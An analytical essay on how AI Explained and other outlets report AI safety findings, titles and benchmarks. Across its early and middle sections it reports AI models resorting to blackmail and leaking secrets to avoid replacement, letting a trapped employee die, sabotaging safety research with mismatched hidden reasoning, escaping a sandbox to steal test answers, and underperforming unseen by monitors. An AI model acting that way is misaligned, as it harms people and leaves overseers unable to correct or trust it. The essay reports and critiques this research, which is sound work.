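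In its reasoning, the model considered accepting the replacement, asking Kyle to discuss it, and threatening to expose the affair. It noted that a discussion would keep "the moral high ground" but probably wouldn't work, then sent Kyle a politely worded threat. According to Philip, this was the most common response in that scenario.

Anthropic then varied the scenario. Models still used blackmail when the replacement would share their goals. When it removed the threat of replacement but left a conflict over goals, models passed company secrets to a competitor. Swapping the goals, so that the model served the world and the board served America, made no difference. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it.

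In the most extreme version, an employee was trapped and running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived", and reported that most models were willing to take actions that would lead to his death. It had to exclude six models from the scenario because they cancelled the alert even when the scenario gave them no reason to let him die. Philip thought, probably correctly, that those six were confused rather than malicious. One Chinese model, Qwen 3, tried to organise the rescue itself, using abilities it didn't have.

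### What the percentages mean

The best-known figure from the study is a blackmail rate of 96%. Other versions of the test produced very different rates:

| Test | Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rates usually quoted | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95–96% |
| Goal of serving American interests | DeepSeek R1 | almost 80% |
| Model considers whether the setting is real and decides it is | Claude Opus 4 | 55% |
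| Model considers whether the setting is real and decides it is a test | Claude Opus 4 | 6.5% |
| Scenario reworked until the model understood it | o3 | 9% |

The first row comes from a SuperDataScience podcast transcript and the rest from Philip's episode. Claude Opus 4 appears three times, with rates from 6.5% to 96%, so a figure for "Claude" is of little use unless the audience also knows which version of the test produced it.

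The o3 row comes from a modified scenario. In the original, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini kept misunderstanding the setup and writing as a human employee called Todd, which o3 did 91% of the time. After much effort, Anthropic cleared up the confusion by adding emails in capital letters from staff who said not to email them. o3 resorted to blackmail only after this change, 9% of the time. Philip asked viewers a question the study can't settle, whether it was embarrassing that o3 kept trying things that couldn't work or encouraging that it tried so many of them before turning to blackmail.

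The gap between 55% and 6.5% suggests that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. But the testers didn't assign runs to the two groups. The grouping depended on what Opus 4 wrote about its situation, and Anthropic cautioned that such statements may not match what a model believes. When the testers didn't raise the question of whether it was a test, the results were closer to those of the 55% group, so models may normally take such a setting for real.

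Philip doesn't say how many trials any of these rates are based on, which matters most for the small differences. He reports that models blackmailed 96% of the time when they had a name and 84% when the testers called them "the AI". With 25 runs of each, that would be 24 against 21, which could easily be luck. With 100 runs of each, a gap that size would come up by chance less than one time in a hundred.

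### Do the models want anything?

Philip spends much of the episode on whether the models want to blackmail anyone. He assumes by default that they want nothing and write whatever continuation of the story their training makes most likely. One of his arguments is that the models gave inconsistent excuses. Some claimed they had been good for the company, others said they disliked Kyle's character, and Claude Sonnet emailed Kyle's wife on the basis of a company policy it had made up.

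Philip also thinks the models responded to the way the story was written. Chekhov's gun is the principle that a gun mentioned early in a story must go off later. A model that has learned this principle will treat the affair and the absent chief executive as details that matter to the plot, and blackmail connects the two. He compares this to the irrelevant details in SimpleBench.

This explanation could be tested by making the affair one of fifty pieces of office gossip. If the model is completing a plot, the rate should fall. If it is pursuing its goal, it should still find the affair and use it.

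Philip's other argument is weaker. He asks why a model with a real plan to protect itself would use blackmail only 55% of the time. But language models generate text partly at random, so one would expect a rate between zero and 100% whether or not the model has anything like a goal.

Anthropic was less sure of the cause. It said the behaviour could come from an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning that this was in the company's interest, or suspicion of the set-up, and it suspected a combination. In a footnote, it allowed that role-playing may have contributed, but added that this would do little to ease concern. That is a good answer for someone deciding whether to let a model send email, since a threat sent in character does the same harm. The cause matters much more for predicting what later models will do, because developers might be able to train away a habit of role-playing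 more easily than a tendency to resist replacement.

### The episode and the headlines

The 26-minute episode covers most of the checklist. Within the first minute, Philip tells viewers that the behaviour has appeared only in the laboratory, with models "backed into a corner". He soon adds that Anthropic knew of no real cases, and that models given an ethical way to reach their goal generally preferred it. He explains the lie about private reasoning and the missing board, and passes on Anthropic's advice to require human approval for actions that can't be undone.

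Philip is less careful when summarising the results. He says early on that "every model you have heard of will resort to blackmail", but more than twenty minutes later he reports that o3 and o4-mini did so very rarely. He also describes rates that varied "from almost never to very often". A viewer who left after two minutes would have the wrong idea about the two OpenAI models. The episode also includes little outside opinion. AI Explained's notes link to a report from the testing group Apollo Research and an essay of "interesting reflections", but nearly everything in the episode is either Anthropic's account or Philip's own reading.

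The headlines leave out much more. The full headline of Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025), in *Fortune*, includes the conditions (a threat to the model's goals or existence) and the source (Anthropic), but leaves out that the company in the test was fictional. The legal scholar Peter Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) has a more alarming title, but its subtitle begins "In recent simulations".

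The Playing in the World Game blog post *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) reposts a video transcript and an article headed "AI goes full HAL", after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The video's narrator says that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee", though the employee was fictional. He also says the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail. They never told the model to blackmail anyone, but they wrote an affair into the scenario and arranged for nobody else to be available.

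One sentence can hold most of the checklist, though a dozen words can't be expected to hold 26 minutes of detail. An example is: "In an Anthropic test that used invented emails and left few other options, some AI models tried blackmail in up to 96% of runs, though the company knows of no real cases." This is a little longer than the *Fortune* headline and would work as the first line of an article, a video description or a spoken introduction.

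### How much time safety gets

The blackmail episode was entirely about safety, but most people come to the channel for coverage of new models. The table uses the channel's chapter lists to estimate how much of each of ten release episodes, from February 2025 to May 2026, concerns safety. The narrow count includes only chapters whose titles clearly concern safety, alignment, misuse or model welfare. The wide count adds chapters that probably contain some of this, such as those on a system card in general, honesty, flattery of users, self-improvement or hacking ability.

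| Episode | Length | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 27:39 | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-4.5 | 25:05 | 0% | 21% |
| Claude 4 | 19:04 | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18:26 | 38% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 min | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 20 min | 42% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 min | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 min | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos | first 25:29 | 44% | 67% |
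| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 min | 18% | 33% |

The times come from mypodcastdata, Philip's Apple Podcasts page and the channel's notes. In AI Explained's Mythos episode, for instance, the decision not to release the model takes 2 minutes 15 seconds, "Alignment, Awareness" runs from 14:49 to 19:52, and "…Emotions?" takes just under four minutes. The notes don't give an end time for the last chapter, so the share is calculated from the first 25 and a half minutes.

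Across the ten episodes combined, the narrow count is 17% and the wide count is 34%. Chapter titles are only a rough guide, because a chapter on benchmarks may contain a warning and a chapter on safety may contain an advertisement. The choice of categories also matters, since counting the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as safety would raise the GPT-5.4 episode from zero to 48%.

All the time in the narrow count went to Anthropic's models. Even in the GPT-5.1 episode, the safety chapters were about hackers who had used Claude. Across these ten episodes, the only chapter title plainly about the safety of an OpenAI or Google model is for two minutes on flattery in GPT-5.1, which fall in the wide count. As with the February episode, the likely reason is that Anthropic publishes more.

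An analyst can correct for this by spending a minute on what a thin document leaves out. It is useful to tell viewers, for example, that Google's card has no section on a topic, because they are unlikely to hear it elsewhere.

### Three accounts of the Mythos card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos, and corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, in two places. Anyone who quoted those passages from the first version repeated the errors.

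AI Explained, Mowshowitz and the news site Ars Technica reported on the card very differently. On AI Explained, Philip covered nearly all of it. Machine-written summaries of his episode by Summify and Video Highlight mostly match, though neither is fully reliable.

According to both summaries, Philip explained that Mythos would lie to reach a goal the user had set but showed no sign of hidden goals. It also helped far less with misuse than earlier models did. He mentioned that an earlier version had broken out of a restricted test environment, as its testers had asked, and then disclosed more than they had requested. He also clarified what the incident had not involved.

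He also covered a training error that gave Anthropic's reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks innocent may learn to hide reasoning that doesn't. This would undermine tests like the blackmail study, in which the testers learned a great deal from reading the model's private reasoning.

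He notes that when testers started Mythos in the middle of a task where it had apparently already begun to misbehave, it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue. In Anthropic's version of this test, the task was safety research that the model had apparently begun to sabotage, and Mythos continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus. Without these rates, readers couldn't tell how often either model continued.

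The summaries leave out the more worrying finding that, when Mythos continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus. Multiplying these rates by how often each model continued gives hidden sabotage in about 4.6% of all Mythos runs and 0.15% of Opus runs, a thirtyfold difference. The rates are too low for the exact ratio to be reliable, but Mythos clearly had the higher rate.

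Mowshowitz's first post concentrates on alignment and on Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk. He said at the start that it leaves out hacking, general capabilities and users' impressions, which he promised to cover later. He told readers that he was taking Anthropic's word about the model's hacking ability because of the bugs already made public and the cooperation of the largest technology firms. He argued that a false claim would quickly backfire.

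His post also includes an argument about the card, which Philip's episode seems to lack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, compared Mythos to a brilliant candidate in an exam on Confucian ethics who knows what the examiner wants to read. On this view, high alignment scores mostly reflect ability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused Anthropic of training away the warning signs and then calling the result aligned.

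Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and helped write the card, replied that it had been fairly open about how far current methods fall short of what much more powerful systems would need. He added that his own drafts had been blunter, which the card does not mention. Mowshowitz said his view was closer to Soares's but thought Soares had been uncharitable.

Mowshowitz also did his own calculation from a trial of how much the model helped people plan difficult laboratory work with a virus. Participants averaged ten critical failures without AI, five with Opus and four with Mythos. Since a single critical failure ruins the work, he put the chance of success with Mythos at about 2%, which is the probability of no failures if they occur independently with an average of four (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018). The same formula gives 0.7% for Opus, so a change from five failures to four would nearly triple the chance.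 But Mowshowitz pointed out that if every attempt fails at the same step, the chance stays at zero.

Philip and Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's productivity figures differently. Technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic reckoned that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times that. According to the summaries, Philip used the figures to explain why faster coding doesn't mean equally fast progress. Mowshowitz accepted the distinction but was troubled that a fourfold improvement caused Anthropic so little concern. Both readings are fair, though the fourfold figure is self-reported.

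Philip and Mowshowitz also drew different conclusions. According to Video Highlight's summary, Philip presented the limited release as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of revenue, and worried that large companies would get the best models first. Mowshowitz was "confident" that Mythos was as well aligned as Anthropic thought, but less confident than the company was, and "getting less confident fast". He argued that the tests could catch a badly misaligned model today, but that a more capable one could learn fairly simple ways to pass them.

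The headline of Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) is only about the 20 hours of psychiatry that Anthropic arranged for Claude. The article calls the system card "a fascinating document" and avoids endorsing the claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release, using phrases such as "supposedly" and "whatever the truth of this claim". It is good at showing general readers how odd the document is, but someone who read only the headline would not guess that the card was mostly about other things.

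The system card is too long for anyone to cover in full. A host of the law firm Paul Weiss's podcast said so at the start of their discussion of it, a courtesy more presenters could copy.

### Relying on the developer's account

Apart from the outside comments, almost all the evidence in these accounts came from Anthropic. Careful readers can tell when a company's argument is weak, but they would need information that isn't public to learn what the company left out.

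In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It also published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report, with an appendix on how the two versions of the review differed. Anyone who covered the report on the day it appeared would have had to return to it in May to include METR's findings.

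In August Anthropic published a risk report that raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) covered it under a headline about Mythos 5 deceiving people and eliminating rivals. The article explains that the rival was another Claude agent, which Mythos 5 shut down in a controlled experiment where several agents competed for resources. The article is fair, but its headline would lead most people to imagine something else.

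On 20 October METR reviewed the August report's case that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

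An analyst who read every page of the public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring. The review is also easy to quote selectively. "METR agrees that the risk is low" and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence far from adequate" are both accurate, but each would mislead on its own. The section heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is better because it includes both METR's doubts about the method and its agreement that the risk was low, but it omits the most important part, which is why the risk is low. A risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they improve, whereas one that is low because of good safeguards might not.

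Developers do disclose embarrassing things. The headings of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include training on misaligned behaviour by mistake and an instance of agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring. No outsider could have discovered either by using the product. These admissions are good evidence that Anthropic is more open than it has to be, but they also show how much the public depends on companies volunteering such information.

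The people who write system cards can have doubts as well. In October 2026 David Robinson, the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson's complaint was about the company's culture and doesn't show that the card is inaccurate. Mowshowitz thought the card was already "screaming" that things were wrong, for readers prepared to notice. An analyst who covered Astra at its launch would have had good reason to reread the card and tell the audience who wrote it.

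The testing may also become less reliable as developers hand more of it to their models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

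## Wording, titles and what audiences take away

Philip calls his podcast "hype-free", and almost all its episode notes end with a link to a "Non-hype Newsletter". Far more people scroll past a video's title than watch the video, so titles are the fairest place to check whether he avoids hype.

### A test for titles

Sensationalism means presenting a finding as stronger, more general or more alarming than its evidence supports. Anyone can turn that definition into a test for a title:

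1. Rewrite the title as a plain statement that could be true or false.
2. Compare the statement with the evidence in the video.
3. Compare the video with the paper or system card behind it.

Steps 2 and 3 check whether the claim has become stronger, broader or more alarming. Taking them separately shows who changed it, since a presenter can exaggerate a careful paper or accurately repeat an exaggerated one. Titles phrased as questions also need rewriting as statements, because they can contain claims. "When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?" presupposes that AI models will blackmail you.

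The test does not depend on tone. The February 2025 title "GPT 4.5 - not so much wow" is a joke, but it can still be a fair verdict on the model.

### Eight AI Explained titles

The table applies the test to eight episodes from Philip's lists for 2025 and 2026. Some of the titles are shortened.

| Title | Plain statement | What the evidence supports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini - they're great, but easy to over-hype (April 2025) | The models are strong, and people may overrate them | Strong results, with doubts about what was in the training data | Pass |
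| Claude 4: Full 120 Page Breakdown (May 2025) | The video covers the whole system card | 20 highlights in under six minutes | Overstates its coverage |
| Apple's 'AI Can't Reason' Claim Seen By 13M+ (June 2025) | Apple claimed that AI can't reason | The words were a stranger's, and Apple's researchers claimed less | Too strong |
| When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why? (June 2025) | AI models will blackmail you | Blackmail in an invented company, with no known real cases | Too general, too alarming |
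| Models Can Auto-Hack Govts (November 2025) | Models can hack governments by themselves | Human hackers picked the targets and steered Claude | Too strong |
| The Two Best AI Models/Enemies Just Got Released Simultaneously (February 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex are the two best models | Opus 4.6 came second on SimpleBench, behind neither of them | Unproven |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks (February 2026) | Benchmarks have stopped working | Good reasons for doubt, alongside a new SimpleBench record | Too general |
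| Claude Mythos: Highlights from 244-page Release (April 2026) | The video has highlights from a long document | More than 30 of them | Pass |

These eight titles include both restrained and dramatic ones, so their failure rate isn't evidence of the channel's usual rate. Most of the failures are also mild. For example, it does no harm if viewers believe that a video covers 120 pages when it covers the best 20 points.

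The blackmail and hacking titles matter more because they could leave someone with a false belief about a danger. Both episodes give a better account than their titles, but only to people who click. Philip's early caveats put the blackmail in context, and the hacking chapters include one called "Hallucinating Hacker", about the model making things up.

The Mythos title is among the plainest on the list, yet the video drew many more views than the channel's average. The subject probably explains most of the difference, but the result suggests that a presenter with a big story loses few views by giving it a plain title.

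### Other channels on the same stories

Other channels and outlets gave their coverage of Mythos a wide range of titles in April 2026. One YouTube video was called *Anthropic Built an AI So Dangerous They Won’t Release It*. The main claim is true, because Anthropic did keep the model from the public over its hacking ability. But it gave the model to a group that included Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Video Highlight's machine-written summary of the video describes that programme as a step before public release, so "won't release it yet" would have been accurate.

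Several others used a question as the title. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* goes on to ask how worried we should be. 80,000 Hours called its explainer *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, and *The Economist* asked how dangerous the model was, as the programmer Ball noted at the time in *Joy and Curiosity 81*. These questions are better than the flat statement because they leave the amount of worry open. They still assume that some worry is warranted, and the evidence justified that in this case.

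Excited wording can be accurate. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing a model's hacking skills, the model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The podcast AI For Humans told listeners that AI models had "literally" broken out of their sandbox. Last Week in AI wrote that a model had "reportedly" escaped and hacked the site to get the answers to its test. Both descriptions are fair, and the plainer one is arguably more disturbing because it includes the motive. The line "THE SINGULARITY MIGHT BE HERE", in capitals in the same AI For Humans notes, is less justified, because the support given there is an interview with OpenAI's chief executive.

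### Did Apple show that AI can't reason?

In early June 2025 a post on X claimed Apple had proved that AI models "don't actually reason at all" and merely memorise patterns. It had 13.7 million views by the time Philip linked to it. X counts views rather than people, so "Seen By 13M+" in the episode's title slightly overstates the audience, and "tens of millions of people" in its first sentence overstates it more.

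The proof was a paper by six researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on problems that become harder by small steps. School maths contests were unsuitable because the questions may be in the training data and nobody can adjust their difficulty. They used four puzzles instead:

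- **Tower of Hanoi**: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping**: swap the red and blue counters on a line with one empty space.
- **River Crossing**: get actors and their agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

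The models had to write out every move without running code, and a program checked each one. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. The main comparison was between two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, and their non-reasoning counterparts.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models pulled ahead on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored close to zero. As they neared that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had plenty of room left to write. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the models failed at about the same size as before.

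The findings are real, but the claim grew with each restatement. The data show that several models from early 2025 couldn't complete long puzzles by hand. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", although they acknowledged that the puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. The post on X dropped "may", "generalizable" and the puzzles. Another channel's video on the paper, *Apple: “AI Can’t Think” — Are They Wrong?*, put quotation marks around a much simpler claim than the one the researchers made.

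#### The rebuttals

Within days, Lawsen (2025) made three main objections in the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote.

One problem was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across, yet the models scored zero for failing. The Apple team had made a plain mistake, and they dropped those cases from a later version of the paper. They explained that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, a vague way of saying that the puzzle can't be solved. But they also pointed out that most models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

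Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room. A model's output has a maximum length, measured in tokens, and he estimated ten tokens per move. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. This is a good objection to including very tall towers, and the later version stops at 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves, or about 4% of the limit. Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before they ran out of room, and suggested that they were choosing to stop early. Some do write that they will stop to avoid going on too long. But the Apple team found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, and stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move.

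Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did very well, though he admitted that he hadn't run enough trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare allowing a program to letting a student use software in an integration exam. That comparison is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided, but somebody choosing a model for work should let it write the program.

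#### Philip's account

Philip answered the post on 12 June in *Apple's 'AI Can't Reason' Claim Seen By 13M+*, after reading all 30 pages of the paper. He mainly argued that none of this was new. Language models have always failed at multiplying long numbers without a calculator because they work by probability, and even with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, they eventually make a mistake.

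The arithmetic partly supports him. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would finish an eight-disk tower, which takes 255 moves, about 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁵). DeepSeek-R1 managed 18.2%, which implies a chance of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it would finish nine disks about 3% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 0% in 25 attempts. An unremarkable error rate can look like a sudden collapse on a chart because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

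A steady error rate doesn't explain everything, because it would make the first mistake no more likely to come early in a tall tower than in a short one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The Apple team also reran R1 with the randomness in its word choice turned off, and R1 failed slightly sooner. That rules out unlucky sampling, though a model can still make mistakes without any randomness.

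Philip was right to reject the post, but he also showed viewers where models fail. In his example, o3 Pro, released that week, thought for 18 minutes and still missed that a glove would fall onto the road. He credited the rebuttal with identifying the impossible puzzles, a flaw he said he had missed.

But he was too hard on the paper. He called the output limit a "fatal weakness", though most of the failures came far below it. He suggested that the Apple team had abandoned maths benchmarks because the results didn't fit their story, but they say they did so because they couldn't separate difficulty from contamination. He also claimed, without any way of knowing, that not a single serious AI researcher would have been surprised.

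The title "Apple finds that reasoning models fail on long puzzles" would pass the test, but it would have drawn far fewer than 13.7 million views.

### How "terrifying" was Claude Mythos?

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that Mythos was "very powerful, and should feel terrifying", according to gentic.news' *Mythos AI Model Card Released, Previewed with Cyber Defenders* (2026), an AI-generated article that gets the date of his post wrong. Philip quoted "terrifying" from Cherny in his episode notes and used it in the name of a chapter lasting nearly five minutes, but left it out of the episode title. Quotation marks are a start, but viewers should also be told that Cherny helps to sell the product.

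Anthropic claimed that Mythos had become much better at finding flaws in software and much better at exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Most coverage merged these two claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) examined the public evidence for each.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also explained why some people had found the two models equally good. They had used either results from an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

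**Finding flaws.** Epoch AI found no benchmark that could settle the question here. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free use into the programme, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

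A presenter could make Mythos look like a revolution or a marketing stunt by citing only one of two cases. Firefox's developers fixed 25 security bugs in January and 423 in April. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks that older models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

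"Terrifying" is a reaction, so the test can't be used to judge it true or false. The claim behind it was about half established. Epoch AI still concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'", because releasing them widely would force everyone to fix flaws much faster.

#### A claim withdrawn

Rob Wiblin, who presented the 80,000 Hours explainer, went further than Philip, calling Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Wiblin later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he wished he hadn't said it.

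He explained the reasoning that had misled him. Mythos seemed able to find serious unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system, as the best state hackers can. Those hackers can get into almost any ordinary device, so he had concluded that Mythos probably could too. He then listed the gaps in this reasoning. Only a few state-level groups have ever broken into iPhones remotely. Anthropic hadn't published enough to show that Mythos could break into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. And an attacker usually has to link several flaws together, so a model that can find them may still not get in.

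He put the chance that Mythos had been oversold at about 50%, but defended the general message that AI had become a huge issue for computer security. As evidence that the jump was real, he cited Anthropic's Firefox comparison, in which Mythos produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. The correction is unusually good because readers can see which step failed, though it would be even better if it appeared beside the original video.

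A reader who works in security replied that the line about any computer leaves out the likelier danger. Attackers who automate parts of their work give defenders less time to react, which can do serious harm even if most systems stay hard to break into.

Philip came back to Mythos twice that month. His notes for 17 April mention "sneaky Mythos disclaimers" and link to a security firm that says it reproduced Anthropic's findings with public models. A week later he spent almost six minutes on a chapter called "Mythos Marketing".

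### Understatement is an error too

A sceptical account can also misrepresent a finding, by presenting it as weaker, narrower or less alarming than the evidence supports. This tends to attract less criticism than exaggeration, because caution looks responsible.

Mythos met plenty of scepticism in April. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted someone who hadn't yet read all the write-ups but thought it "smells overhyped". The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was more measured, describing the model as "a step up" at a time when AI models' hacking ability was already improving quickly.

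Quinn reported the same evaluation on the news site Digit, with the summary that Mythos was powerful on isolated tasks but "struggles more" with complex attack chains. That was a fair description of the version AISI had tested. By 11 June, however, AISI had also tested the stronger version Anthropic gave to its partners. Epoch AI reported that this version completed all of Cooling Tower, one of AISI's two simulated networks, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. Anyone who had learned in April that Mythos couldn't manage long attacks therefore had outdated information within two months.

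The viral post about Apple's paper also held up badly. In July 2025, about six weeks after it appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, working in ordinary language without tools. This doesn't contradict the paper's puzzle results, since an Olympiad proof is far shorter than a thousand-move Tower of Hanoi solution, but it was a bad surprise for anyone who had concluded from the post that AI can't reason. The title of Philip's September 2024 essay, *No, LLMs still can't reason like humans*, held up better, though the leading models matched people on his test within two years.

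Calling a model "on trend" can also understate how much has changed, even when the description is accurate. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought that Mythos arguably did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that it had still crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary".

The remedy is to state the date and model version with every limitation. "Mythos struggles with long attacks" stopped being true after a few weeks, but "AISI's first tests in April found that Mythos struggled with long attacks" will stay true.

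### Where exaggeration starts

The best evidence on how claims become exaggerated comes from health reporting. Sumner and colleagues' *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and 668 related news stories. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did, and 40% gave more direct advice.

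When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't. Exaggerated releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

An AI developer's launch post serves as the press release for a model, and analysts read it alongside the system card. Sumner's evidence suggests that the most useful thing analysts can do is compare the two before writing a title. They may also need to check the primary source, since the Apple paper's own title and conclusion went beyond its data.

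Audiences also influence how presenters word titles. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed experiments in which Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story, with about 105,000 versions and 5.7 million clicks. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, so 1,000 clicks would become 1,023. The effect is small, but a presenter who always chooses the more negative title will drift towards alarm.

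Presenters may also fear that caveats make them look unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a figure with a numerical range made people see it as less certain but only slightly lowered their trust in the figure and its source. Vague wording, such as saying the true number could be higher or lower, lowered trust more. A presenter who shows METR's time horizon on screen with its full interval should therefore lose very little trust, and less than one who calls the estimate "pretty rough".

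Headlines about AI can change what people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry overall. This undercuts the common complaint that coverage of extreme risks distracts from present harms. The experiments measured concern, however, so they don't show whether the headlines left people better informed.

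### Who is watching, and what they learn

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, 65% had watched news video on social platforms in the past week, up from 52% in 2020. About 30% used YouTube for news each week. However, 47% named online influencers and personalities as a major source of false or misleading information, the same share that named national politicians.

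The Pew Research Center (2024) found in *America's News Influencers* that 21% of American adults, and 37% of those under 30, regularly got news from influencers on social media. Of these regular users, 65% thought it had helped them understand current events better, and 9% thought it had left them more confused. These figures measure how much people feel they have learned, which can be quite different from how much they actually learned.

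The most ambitious attempt to put a value on videos about AI comes from people who fund and promote work on AI safety. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, borrowed their approach from GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by how much good a dollar does. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

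The last three factors are judgements. "Audience" is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence. "Fidelity" compares the video with the average one by Robert Miles, a British presenter known for explaining AI safety. A video scores a half if you would swap two minutes of it for one minute of his. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one you want to spread.

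Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advert would buy about 24 adjusted minutes.

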